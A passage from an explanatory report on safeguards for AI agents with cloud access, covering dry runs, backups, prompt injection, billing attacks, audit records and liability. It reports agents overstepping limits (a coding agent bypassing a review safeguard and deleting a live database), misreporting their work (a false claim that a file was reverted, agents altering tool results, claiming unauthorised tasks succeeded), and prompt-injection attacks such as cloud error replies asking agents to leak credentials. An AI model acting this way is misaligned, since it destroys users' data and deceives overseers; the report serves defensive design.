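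A test copy also helps catch a wrong table or a doubled total. The function refreshes the copy, compares each day's total with the live one, and stops if any day has changed by more than, say, 20%. An $80,000 total where the dashboard had $50,000 would fail that check. But the copy has to resemble the live system closely for the comparison to be useful, and it mustn't be connected to the regional offices' real email addresses.

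### Dry runs

A dry run of the November refresh might return this:

```
plan:            7f3a
rows replaced:   412,000 in sales_daily (production)
dates:           2026-11-01 to 2026-11-30
hand-made edits
  overwritten:   12
emails:          6
valid until:     14:20
```

It would show the twelve-month mistake and the accountant's twelve corrections, which nobody would have thought to ask about. It wouldn't show that the finance team is closing the books unless an engineer had built in that check.

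A model can skip a dry run that is only recommended. The function can prevent this by refusing any real run that doesn't include a valid plan number, and by rejecting the number if the data has changed since the dry run. Railway had a similar safeguard in its dashboard, where changes wait for review until someone deploys them. Abdelwahab admits that the agent bypassed this by calling an older interface directly. A dry run for `volumeDelete` might have helped PocketOS if the interface had required it and its output had named the live database. But if only the agent had read the output, it could still have gone ahead.

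### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. This is the protection that would most clearly have saved PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss almost immediately. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, as it announced on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026).

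A 48-hour waiting period is short for an office. If the assistant deletes November's data at five o'clock on Friday 4 December, the waiting period ends at five on Sunday, before the sales manager is back at work. The waiting period should be longer than a month for figures that people look at once a month.

The delay also covers only the operations it was built for. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad) describes how a children's science class business lost its bookings, customer records and financial records in May to a command that deleted everything inside its database. Railway's safeguards for deleted volumes didn't apply because the volume itself was intact, and the business had no backups. Another customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), reports in *Production Data Loss* having replaced a volume and learned that the 48-hour delay applies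 if the old volume was deleted but apparently not if it was wiped. `delete_partition` removes data inside a dataset, so a provider's delay on deleted volumes wouldn't help recover November's sales data. The company's engineers would have to add a delay to `delete_partition` itself.

Waiting periods can also confuse whoever asked for the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw volumes still listed after deleting them, assumed the deletion had failed and kept re-running the command. An agent might do the same and then try something more forceful. A reply such as "scheduled for deletion on 8 January" would make that less likely. The identity that requested the deletion shouldn't be able to shorten the waiting period.

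### Versioned data

A versioned table keeps the old figures when new ones arrive. For example, if the dashboard shows version 17, the refresh writes version 18 and the dashboard switches to it. To undo the refresh, an engineer points the dashboard back at version 17. Versioning therefore makes it possible to recover when a job replaces good numbers with bad ones. Delayed deletion doesn't help in that case because the job deletes nothing.

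Keeping old versions of a table this size is cheap. At 200 bytes a row, 412,000 rows take up about 82 MB, which costs less than a cent a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Very large tables need a limit on how many versions to keep, and that limit determines the date on the manager's form.

Restoring version 17 leaves out any late sales that shops sent in after the refresh, and any report that used version 18 needs to run again. Keeping a separate version of each day's data helps, because an engineer can then restore 1 November without changing the rest of the month.

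Keeping old versions of a table doesn't help if someone deletes the whole table or the disk it is on. According to Crane, PocketOS's backups had this weakness, because one command deleted both the data and the copies.

### Backups under other credentials

A proper backup survives a mistake by anyone who can change the original. The company can copy `sales_daily` every night to a separate cloud account, using an identity that can add copies but not delete them. The assistant, the manager and `run_backfill` have no access to that account.

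With a nightly copy of this kind, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings when it first restored its data, instead of three months. Such a copy would also have helped the science classes, because a separate copy survives the deletion of a disk, a database or a single table.

When a company restores a backup, it loses any changes made since the last good copy, and people have to work without the data until the restore finishes. Backups can fail, as TV4's did, so an engineer should test them every few months by restoring one, preferably on a quiet day. The company also has to keep old copies for longer than it takes someone to notice a mistake, or every copy will contain the wrong figures.

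Railway customers have to turn on ordinary backups themselves for each service. This is a poor default for people who come to Railway through an agent, because they may not know that backups are a separate feature, though it may be reasonable for engineers. Abdelwahab expects more people to arrive through agents. The owner of the lost bookings suggested that Railway's database template include an off-site copy from the start.

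### Compensating actions

A company can't take back an email it has sent, so it can only send another one to correct it. The second email is a compensating action, meaning one that offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Accountants do the same when they correct a wrong entry with an opposite one and leave both in the books.

Engineers can write a compensating action for each step of a pipeline. If a later step fails, the software works backwards through the steps that have finished:

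| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Switch the dashboard to version 18 | Switch it back to version 17 |
| Email the six regional offices | Email a correction with the right figures |
| Order stock based on the new figures | Cancel the order, if the supplier still allows it |

These actions can fail and need retries, so they should be idempotent too. Otherwise, the offices may receive the same correction three times. The actions also become less effective over time. For example, a correction comes too late if an office has already cut its staff rota because of a wrong report.

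An apology doesn't undo a sent email or a placed order, so the pipeline should take these steps last, after the data has passed its checks. It could also hold emails for an hour and offer a "cancel" button, which would have let the manager stop the emails after spotting the doubled total on the dashboard. The hold would also delay correct reports by an hour, which hardly matters for monthly figures but would matter for a fraud warning.

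### Who presses undo

The assistant is a bad choice for repairing its own mistake. Abdelwahab observes that a person who realises they have made an error stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse. The false report that a configuration file had been reverted is further evidence of this.

It is safer to start by removing the assistant's write permission and pausing the pipeline, so that nothing overwrites the evidence or the remaining data. The owner of the science classes' database similarly saved a snapshot of the damaged files before restarting anything, and was then trying to reconstruct the records from the database's internal log.

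For a simple overwrite, the sales manager could have a button that restores the previous version without using a model. The button should show the totals before and after. It should also stop working once finance has used the new figures to close the month, because restoring the old ones would then be another change to live data that the manager can't judge.

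## Outside text that steers an action or raises the bill

The assistant can do harm even when the manager's request is clear and the company's software works properly, because during a task it reads text that other people wrote. Someone outside the company can write that text to change what the assistant does or how much it spends.

### Prompt injection

Suppose the November refresh fails and the sales manager asks the assistant why. The assistant reads the error log, which includes the order that the function couldn't process and a comment that the customer typed into a web form. The model receives the question and the log as one stream of text, and may follow the comment if it reads like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can lead the assistant to use its access to the company's cloud account on behalf of a customer who has none, which is known as a confused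 deputy problem.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud providers should accurately record what users send, and that a log that works correctly therefore passes an attacker's words on to every program that reads it. The files that shops send in, the tables built from them and the replies from outside tools can also carry such text.

Even a reply from the company's own cloud provider can contain instructions for an AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool in early December 2026 received error replies with directions for AI agents to send back the user's login name, the computer's internet address, the agent's own instructions and a list of its tools. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There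 is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer checked that the connection had a valid security certificate, but this only confirms who sent a reply, not that its contents are safe to follow.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that read cloud logs and could run any command. Shah planted 32 texts in realistic logs, error reports and similar records, ran each five times per model, and intercepted the commands before they took effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 53.8% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2%. When Shah told the models only to investigate and report, seven of the eight ran the planted command in less than 2% of runs, but Llama still did so in 30%.

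These models are now old, but two of Shah's other findings probably matter more than the rates. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of runs on harmless logs, some of which described completed repairs. Commercial filters for prompt injection hardly helped. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Amazon's filter didn't inspect tool results.

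A more reliable protection is to let the assistant that explains failures read logs but not change anything. The company can also remove text the explanation doesn't need, such as the customer's comment, and pass on the error code, file name and time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which misleading records led agents to compromise the systems they managed. Cleaning the records according to their structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

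It is unclear how often any of this happens outside tests. OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in its August 2026 risk list, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes relatively few recorded cases.

### Denial of wallet

Some attackers may want to run up the company's bill instead. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined this attack for serverless computing as deliberately and repeatedly triggering a victim's functions until the charges exhaust the victim's money. It resembles denial of service, in which an attacker floods a website until it stops responding, but on a serverless platform the website stays up and its owner pays for the extra runs.

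Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack, so they worked from known denial-of-service methods and simulations. They focused especially on slow attacks, which resemble ordinary customer traffic. For example, sending one request a second to a public function that costs a fifth of a cent per run adds up to about $5,200 in 30 days. If each run takes a minute, only 60 copies run at once, far below a limit of a thousand. A stricter limit would hold down the bill, but it could also cause an outage by turning away real customers.

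An attacker can raise a company's bill without sending any requests by controlling the replies of one tool the company has already connected to its agent, because the agent makes the calls and the company pays for them. The 2026 OWASP list includes the broader risk, which it calls "unbounded consumption", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### Paying for the same reply again

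A model typically has no memory of its own between calls. To continue a conversation, the host (or the model provider on its behalf) sends the earlier messages and tool replies again, and the provider charges for them as new input. Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each tool reply has T. The first call has P tokens of input, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and so on up to P + (N−1)T for the last of N calls. Added together:

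```
total input = N·P + (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (N−1))·T
            = N·P + N(N−1)/2 · T
```

With P = 2,000, T = 5,000 and N = 20, the total is 20 × 2,000 + 190 × 5,000 = 990,000 tokens. If the host sent only the latest reply with each call, the total would be 135,000 tokens. Doubling the number of calls to 40 roughly quadruples the original total, to 3,980,000 tokens.

This happens in every long conversation. It becomes an attack when someone pads the replies and words them so that the agent keeps making more requests. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in September across 243 runs with six families of models, including normal sessions for comparison. In the most extreme run, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call.

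That ratio makes the attack look worse than it is, because the first call can be very short. In the example above, the ratio is 990,000 ÷ 2,000 = 495, but with a starting prompt of 100 tokens it would be 9,520. Normal sessions also multiply their input, by a median of about 36 for GPT-4o. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal one. Of the 69 attack sessions with a price, 51 cost more than ten cents.

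A few dollars matter little to a company unless the attack affects thousands of sessions or an agent that runs unattended. The accidental loop at the financial-services company cost about $50,000. Zhang and colleagues also counted only model fees. If a misleading reply got the assistant to run the November refresh 20 times, the functions alone would cost 20 × $200 = $4,000.

The models in the main test were old, and newer ones may stop sooner. But the repeated charge doesn't depend on the text misleading the model. In a small check with GPT-5.5, the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first reply of a three-page search. The model finished the task correctly, but each of the three later calls had about 400 extra input tokens.

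### Limits in the host, and shorter histories

Zhang and colleagues propose four limits, which the host checks before it sends a reply back to the model. These are their middle settings:

| What the host limits | Middle setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per session |
| Growth from one call to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first input if the growth is also above 2,000 |
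| Tool use | 5 rounds in a row, 3 calls per round, 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 per session |

In the worked example, the fifth call would have 22,000 tokens of input. The size limit would stop that call, so the company would pay for 38,000 tokens instead of 990,000.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, middle and relaxed settings, and the limits stopped all of them. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built attacks that stayed below the growth limit. The other three limits caught those, at a cost of at most 10.5 cents each. The spending limit caps each session, but it takes effect only after a call exceeds it, which is why the cost could go half a cent over the 10-cent limit.

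The limits can also interrupt ordinary work. The growth limit interrupted only 2 of 1,050 normal runs, but the limit of five rounds in a row interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs of 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers applied the five-round limit only to sessions whose history was also growing, it interrupted none of the 60, although the ten-cent limit still stopped seven of them. A company would have to set these limits based on its own normal sessions.

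The host can also send the model less history. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on 12 tasks that needed information from earlier replies, using two model providers. Keeping every reply in full worked on at least 10 tasks with each provider. Deleting the earlier replies worked on only 2. The third method used ordinary software, rather than another model, to replace each old reply with a short list of its facts. It worked on 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other.

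Keeping full histories raised average costs by 21.2–35.9% on a separate set of tasks with padded replies, but those sessions were so cheap that the typical difference was about a hundredth of a cent. Compression is therefore worth the effort mainly for long sessions.

Few connectors have their own limits. The researchers read the complete code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for MCP servers and related software, and verified that 17 had at least one of the four kinds of safeguard. Only one limited cost, and none had all four. The other 78 may still be safe to use, because the limits may be in a company's settings or its host. The maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit told the researchers that limiting what goes back to the model is the host's job. The sales manager's company should ask the vendor of its chat application about these limits.

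### Outside data may inform but not authorise

Filters and warnings in the prompt both rely on recognising hostile text. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a check between the agent and its tools. Outside data may inform the agent's decision, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or someone's explicit consent can authorise an action.

Suppose the customer's comment leads the assistant to propose `delete_partition`. AIRGuard handles the call in four steps:

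1. It records the type of action, the target, the expected effect and the text that most influenced the proposal.
2. It looks for a grant of authority that covers the action. Each grant has an issuer, a scope and an expiry time, and AIRGuard rejects any grant whose issuer is a web page or a tool reply.
3. If the action is sensitive, it estimates the risk. A high estimate makes the response stricter, but a low one can't make up for missing authority.
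4. It then allows the call, asks the user, runs the call in isolation or blocks it, among other options. It also keeps a history, to catch combinations such as reading a password and then contacting an outside address.

The assistant can still use the comment to help explain why the refresh failed. But the manager only asked a question, so nothing authorises a deletion. AgentCap checks where sensitive values came from, while AIRGuard checks whether anyone with authority wanted the action.

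Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks in May. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-ons and helper files, and 50 ordinary tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 ordinary ones, carried out through MCP tools in areas such as finance and law. Each table cell shows the result without AIRGuard, then with it.

| Model | AgentTrap: attacks that succeeded | AgentTrap: ordinary tasks completed | DTAP-150: attacks that succeeded | DTAP-150: ordinary tasks completed |
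|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

AIRGuard blocked most attacks, but on DTAP-150 agents using it completed 11 to 18 fewer of every 100 ordinary tasks. Half of that benchmark's malicious tasks are direct attacks rather than instructions planted in data, so its figures don't measure prompt injection alone.

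With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, putting the policy in the prompt lowered successful attacks from 22% to 17% without reducing ordinary task completion, while enforcing it in software lowered them to 4%. The attacks that still succeeded on AgentTrap with the two GPT models mostly involved a decisive step that AIRGuard hadn't flagged as risky. Like any gate, AIRGuard also can't stop calls that bypass it.

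### Why the sales manager is unlikely to notice

The manager usually sees only the assistant's final answer, which an attacker can also influence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

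Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt than the participants, who could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

Many applications also show a history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The harmful actions in the competition were closely related to the agent's task. An engineer might wonder why the agent needed to delete anything to explain a failed refresh, but the manager has seen `delete_partition` only as a normal part of refreshing data, if at all.

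Denial of wallet is even harder to spot because the task can still succeed. All eight sessions in the check with GPT-5.5 gave the right answer, with or without padding. The manager gets the figures, and someone else receives the bill later. The host could show the number of calls and the cost beside their usual values, but it is safer for the software to compare them and stop the session automatically if they are too high.

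### When the task needs the outside text

The company can hide a customer's comment from an assistant that explains errors, but it can't hide a regional office's email when the manager asks the assistant to handle it, because the email contains the request. Suppose the office wants its November figures recomputed and adds that finance has finished closing the month. The refresh can go ahead if that is true, but if the assistant acts on a false claim, it causes the damage that the month-end rule was meant to prevent.

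Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no rule can fully solve this problem. If nothing an agent can check distinguishes a true claim from a false one, it must act on both with the same probability, p. It will then wrongly refuse a share 1 − p of the true claims and wrongly accept a share p of the false ones. These error rates add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious lowers one only by raising the other. The proof doesn't show how often such pairs occur, which depends on what the agent can check.

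Newer models resist planted instructions much better than plausible requests from people. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, with a planted instruction, with a message from someone who had no authority to change the task, or with neither. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of tasks with neither, 93.7% with the planted instruction and 45.6% with the message. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 90.8%, 90.7% and 66.7%. About half the time that agents read such a message, they acted on it and told the user that the task had succeeded.

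The researchers wrote these messages to be tempting, so the drop may not be the same size in an office. But a sales manager's colleagues send requests like these every day, usually without meaning any harm.

Agents are less likely to exceed their authority when the user sets clear limits. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, an email thread contained one request that the agent could carry out and another that needed approval. GPT-5.4 wrongly carried out the second request in 34% of cases, but in none after the user had stated that outside messages needed sign-off. The same statement reduced the older GPT-5.2's error rate from 65% to 12%.

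The other remedy is to give the agent a reliable source to check the email against. The email can supply the region and the dates, while the company's software checks finance's own calendar to see whether the month is closed. If no internal record can settle a claim, someone has to ask finance, using contact details that didn't come from the email.

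## Records, responsibility and who pays

Suppose that on Thursday 3 December the assistant takes the sales manager's "refresh last months figures" to mean twelve months and runs up the $14,400 bill for functions and address lookups. On Monday, the head of IT opens the cloud's log to find out who started it. If the connector uses the shared service identity, the entry might look like this:

```
time:       2026-12-03 13:42:10
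caller:     assistant-pipelines
operation:  run function
resource:   run_backfill
result:     success
```

Every line in this entry is correct, but `assistant-pipelines` makes calls for everyone in sales and finance. The head of IT can't tell from the entry who asked for the job, what they typed or whether anyone approved it.

### What a record has to contain

Tracing the job from the sentence to the bill takes seven pieces of information, here under one job number:

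```
job:             b-2291
person:          the sales manager, signed in to the staff assistant
request:         "refresh last months figures"
interpretation:  daily sales, the last twelve months, live system
approval:        none asked for
identity used:   assistant-pipelines
command:         run_backfill("sales_daily", "2025-12-01",
                              "2026-11-30", "production")
effects:         1,200,000 files processed, 4,944,000 rows replaced,
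                 6 emails sent, $14,400 charged
```

The request and the interpretation need separate lines because the mistake happened when the model interpreted the request. From the command alone, the head of IT would conclude that the manager had asked for a year of data. Two industry coalitions have also told NIST, the US standards agency, that they want records to distinguish what a person intended from what an agent carried out, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

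The host should save the model's interpretation of the user's request before the job runs. If someone asks the model for it afterwards, the answer, like the "confession" at PocketOS, is a new explanation rather than a record from before the job.

An approval also needs to specify what it covers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an approval counts only if it came before the call and covers that exact session, action, tool and set of values. If the manager had approved a refresh for November and the model had then sent a command for twelve months, the record would show a job without approval.

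No single system holds all seven pieces. The chat application has the sentence and the approval, the connector has the command, and the cloud has the identity and the charges. On AWS's agent gateway, the function can store the request's identifier with everything it changes, and the host can keep a list that links identifiers to people. Each job that starts another has to pass the identifier on, or the later jobs can't be traced back to the request. With delegated credentials, the cloud's log would name the manager, but it wouldn't contain the sentence and might not show whether the manager or the assistant made the call.

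The model shouldn't write these records or be able to edit them. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. An office assistant would presumably do this much less often, but a company can't use a record as evidence about an agent that could have changed it.

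A hash makes later changes visible. It is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. After the nth entry, the host computes

```
h(n) = H(entry 1, entry 2, ..., entry n)
```

and sends the result to a separate account. If someone later edits entry 3, the recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. This doesn't help if the entry was wrong when the host wrote it.

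These records also store what employees type, which may include customers' names or remarks about colleagues. The company should limit who can read the records and should delete them after a fixed period, but not before the bill has arrived and finance has closed that month's accounts.

### Who could have prevented the loss

Once the company knows what happened, it can ask who should have stopped it. Only the manager knew which months the sentence meant, and reading two dates on a form takes seconds. People who are never held responsible for their mistakes also have little reason to read carefully. But nobody showed this manager a form or a price, and a form might not have helped, since participants in Yan's study approved many unrequested actions even when the prompts were in plain language. Staff who expect to pay for a mistake may hide it, and a runaway job gets more expensive while they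 do.

The employer connected the tool, set its permissions and benefits from the faster refreshes. A rule rejecting jobs longer than 31 days would have prevented this loss, and one of the employer's engineers could have written it in a few minutes. It is harder to expect such a rule from a five-person firm without an engineer, which may have a working connector only because Google Cloud switched it on by default.

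The assistant's maker controls the only software that has the user's request, the interpretation of it and the resulting command before anything runs. That software can show the user the dates the job will cover and wait for an answer. However, the maker doesn't know the customer's data or prices, and a twelve-month refresh that one customer didn't intend may be routine for another.

The model misread the sentence, so there is a case for holding its developer responsible. One improvement in training protects every company that uses the model, while each employer has to repair its own connector. But the developer knows nothing about the company's month-end rules. If it had to pay for every wrong guess, it would have good reason to train the model to ask about everything, and staff would stop using the assistant.

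The cloud provider sets the prices, measures usage and can stop the job, but it also earns money from overruns, which weakens its incentive to prevent them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites a proposal that computing providers should act as record-keepers and enforcers for the most advanced AI. The proposal wasn't about customers' bills, but the provider is similarly well placed to act on those. However, it can't tell a mistaken twelve-month refresh from a deliberate one without knowing what the customer wanted. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual requests to a model affects users' privacy more than monitoring training does.

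A sensible way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the loss most easily. For the $14,400 refresh, the employer probably could have, because it knew that nobody in sales needs to recompute a year of data from a chat window. The assistant's maker would bear more of the responsibility if the assistant's confirmation form had shown the wrong dates, and the cloud provider would bear more if it offered no limit that the company could have set. By the same test, Railway is largely responsible for the loss at PocketOS, because it already delayed deletions made in its dashboard and could have done the same for deletions by software.

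### What the contracts provide

The contracts in force don't apply that test. Under the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated on 1 June, the customer is responsible for all activity in its account, whether or not it authorised the activity, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. The customer also counts as having taken any action that it permits or helps anyone else to take. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists a version dated 14 August that keeps this second rule. These rules cover the assistant whether or not they mention AI, because it used credentials that the company had given it.

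Several other terms matter here:

- The customer has to pay its fees in full, so the company can't withhold the $14,400 because it believes AWS owes it money. AWS may charge interest of 1.5% a month on late payments, or $216 for the first month.
- AWS generally isn't liable for lost profits or for the value of the customer's data. Backups are the customer's job.
- The agreement generally limits either side's total liability to what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous twelve months. The limit doesn't apply to the customer's usage fees.

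A company that spends $3,000 a month on the affected services could therefore usually recover at most $36,000 from AWS, while its bill for a runaway job has no upper limit. AWS bills the company because the agreement is with the company, and whether it can recover anything from the manager depends on employment law. Someone who opened an account alone, with their own card, owes the full amount personally.

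The fee terms give no right to a refund for mistaken use. AWS did reduce the DN42 operator's bill by about 70%, and Hua and colleagues mention that Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund after the company's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. Both cases were publicised, so they don't show how often providers refuse. A company asking for a reduction should do so quickly and attach the full record, which at least shows that the job was a mistake and when someone stopped it.

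Claims against the model's developer face similar limits. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a company that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, less than half the cost of the refresh, and only if it showed that the developer was liable.

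Customers of other clouds should check their contracts for the same points: who is responsible for activity in the account, whether they can withhold disputed fees, what the liability limit excludes, and whether they have a right to a refund.

### What the law on automated contracts settles

In most of the United States, the company probably could not successfully argue that it never agreed to buy a twelve-month job because no person chose one. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each action. It allows two of them to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed it. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

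In their comments, the drafters treat such a program as a tool, and its actions as those of the person using it. In 1999, they already recognized that AI might one day act autonomously instead of following preset instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition.

The Act also has a rule for mistakes. An individual can escape the effect of an error if all of the following are true:

1. The individual made the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent.
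2. That agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
3. The individual promptly reported it and said that they didn't intend to be bound.
4. They took reasonable steps to return what they had received, or to destroy it if told to.
5. They hadn't used it or benefited from it.

The sales manager does not meet the first condition because the assistant is on the manager's own side. If the assistant made the error, then under the comments any error-checking procedure the parties had agreed on governs the dispute. If they had not agreed on one, their contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

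The rule fits better when a freelancer types the wrong month into a cloud provider's own chatbot and the chatbot starts the job at once. But the comments rule out this remedy for anyone who has received a benefit they can't return, and the freelancer can't return computing time. A court would have to decide whether a useless refresh is a benefit.

A provider can avoid the rule by adding a confirmation screen, which the comments encourage. People approve many prompts they should refuse, so the screen may protect the provider better than the customer.

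The Act is law only where a legislature has enacted it, as Maine's did in *§9414. Automated transaction* and *§9410. Effect of change or error*.

In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer international model, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law attributes an automated action to whoever uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. The guide's factors for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three point to the sales manager's employer.

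An optional article would help the employer more. It stops the other side from relying on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew this or should have known. A provider whose own warning system had flagged the refresh as abnormal might find it harder to deny that it should have known. But the parties can agree to exclude the article, and a cloud provider could write that exclusion into its standard terms. The model law also doesn't cover claims against the company that supplies the automated system, and it has no legal force until a country enacts it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that businesses could include in their contracts, but the European Law Institute hadn't approved the May working draft.

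In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

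The decision in *Moffatt* makes it harder for a company to blame its software, but it was a small claim about wrong information given to a consumer. The chatbot hadn't started or deleted anything. Air Canada also failed to submit the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether such terms could have protected it. If a cloud provider's chatbot told the sales manager that a refresh would cost $40, the manager's company could cite *Moffatt* by analogy, but the provider would submit its terms. The case doesn't help a company whose own assistant runs up its cloud bill.

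### Official guidance

Recent US guidance on agents is voluntary or unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project that would link agents to particular users, link actions to the agent that took them, and track where prompts and data came from. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to make logs tamper-proof, and how to tie an action back to a person's authorisation. The paper doesn't discuss spending limits for agents.

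The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments, but its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments, so the practical guide that the paper promised will probably not appear soon. NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

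The companies that answered a separate NIST request mostly recommend the same things. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that they most often advised combining least privilege, isolation and runtime controls. Some of the companies giving this advice, such as Palo Alto and Splunk, sell security products. Several respondents also warned that logging standards are underdeveloped, so a company that wants the record described above has to design much of it itself.

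The most concrete document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards agency NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. Its ten practices include keeping evidence, shutting down undesired activity, and checking containment before an agent resumes work. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. The document covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed and break the operator's limits. The PocketOS deletion seems to fit that definition. The twelve-month refresh may not, because the assistant was trying to follow an instruction and the company had set no limit on dates.

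### Rules a company can set itself

With so little outside regulation, the company's own rules matter most. It can start with a list of approved workflows and let the assistant start nothing else. An entry might look like this:

```
workflow:        refresh monthly sales
who may ask:     sales managers
owner:           the data engineer for the sales pipeline
limits:          sales_daily or sales_regional, at most 31 days
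budget:          $1,500 a run and $3,000 a month, charged to sales
level:           2
how to stop it:  stop button, or the engineer on call
last stop test:  17 November 2026, took 4 minutes
```

The owner should be able to change the workflow, because a person who can't fix it can only receive complaints about it. If the owner leaves, the workflow should stay switched off until someone else takes over. If refreshes are charged to the sales department, the people who ask for them will see the cost. An ordinary November refresh with lookups costs $1,200, which fits the budget, but the twelve-month job would stop at $1,500 if the function reserves money before each file.

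The level depends on the worst thing the job can do:

| Level | What the job can do | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read data or change a test copy | Nothing, if the job is within budget |
| 2 | Replace live data that the company can restore | The person asking confirms the dates, effects and maximum cost |
| 3 | Delete data, contact people outside the team or change another department's figures | The owner of the affected data approves |

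A sales refresh that emails the regional offices belongs at level 3, unless the engineers hold the emails back for separate approval. For cloud jobs, the consequences of an action are probably a better guide to how much oversight it needs than the agent's autonomy, although the Technology Policy Institute reports that respondents want oversight to increase with autonomy. A single click that changes the accounts needs much more supervision than an agent that works alone all night but only reads data.

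The stop procedure needs a regular test on the staging copy. Someone starts a large job, presses the stop button and times how long until the last run ends. The button has to block new runs, empty the queue and pause the scheduler, or retries will start the job again. It also has to work without the model. If functions and lookups cost $12 a minute, a four-minute stop costs $48, and a stop that takes two hours because nobody knows the password costs $1,440.

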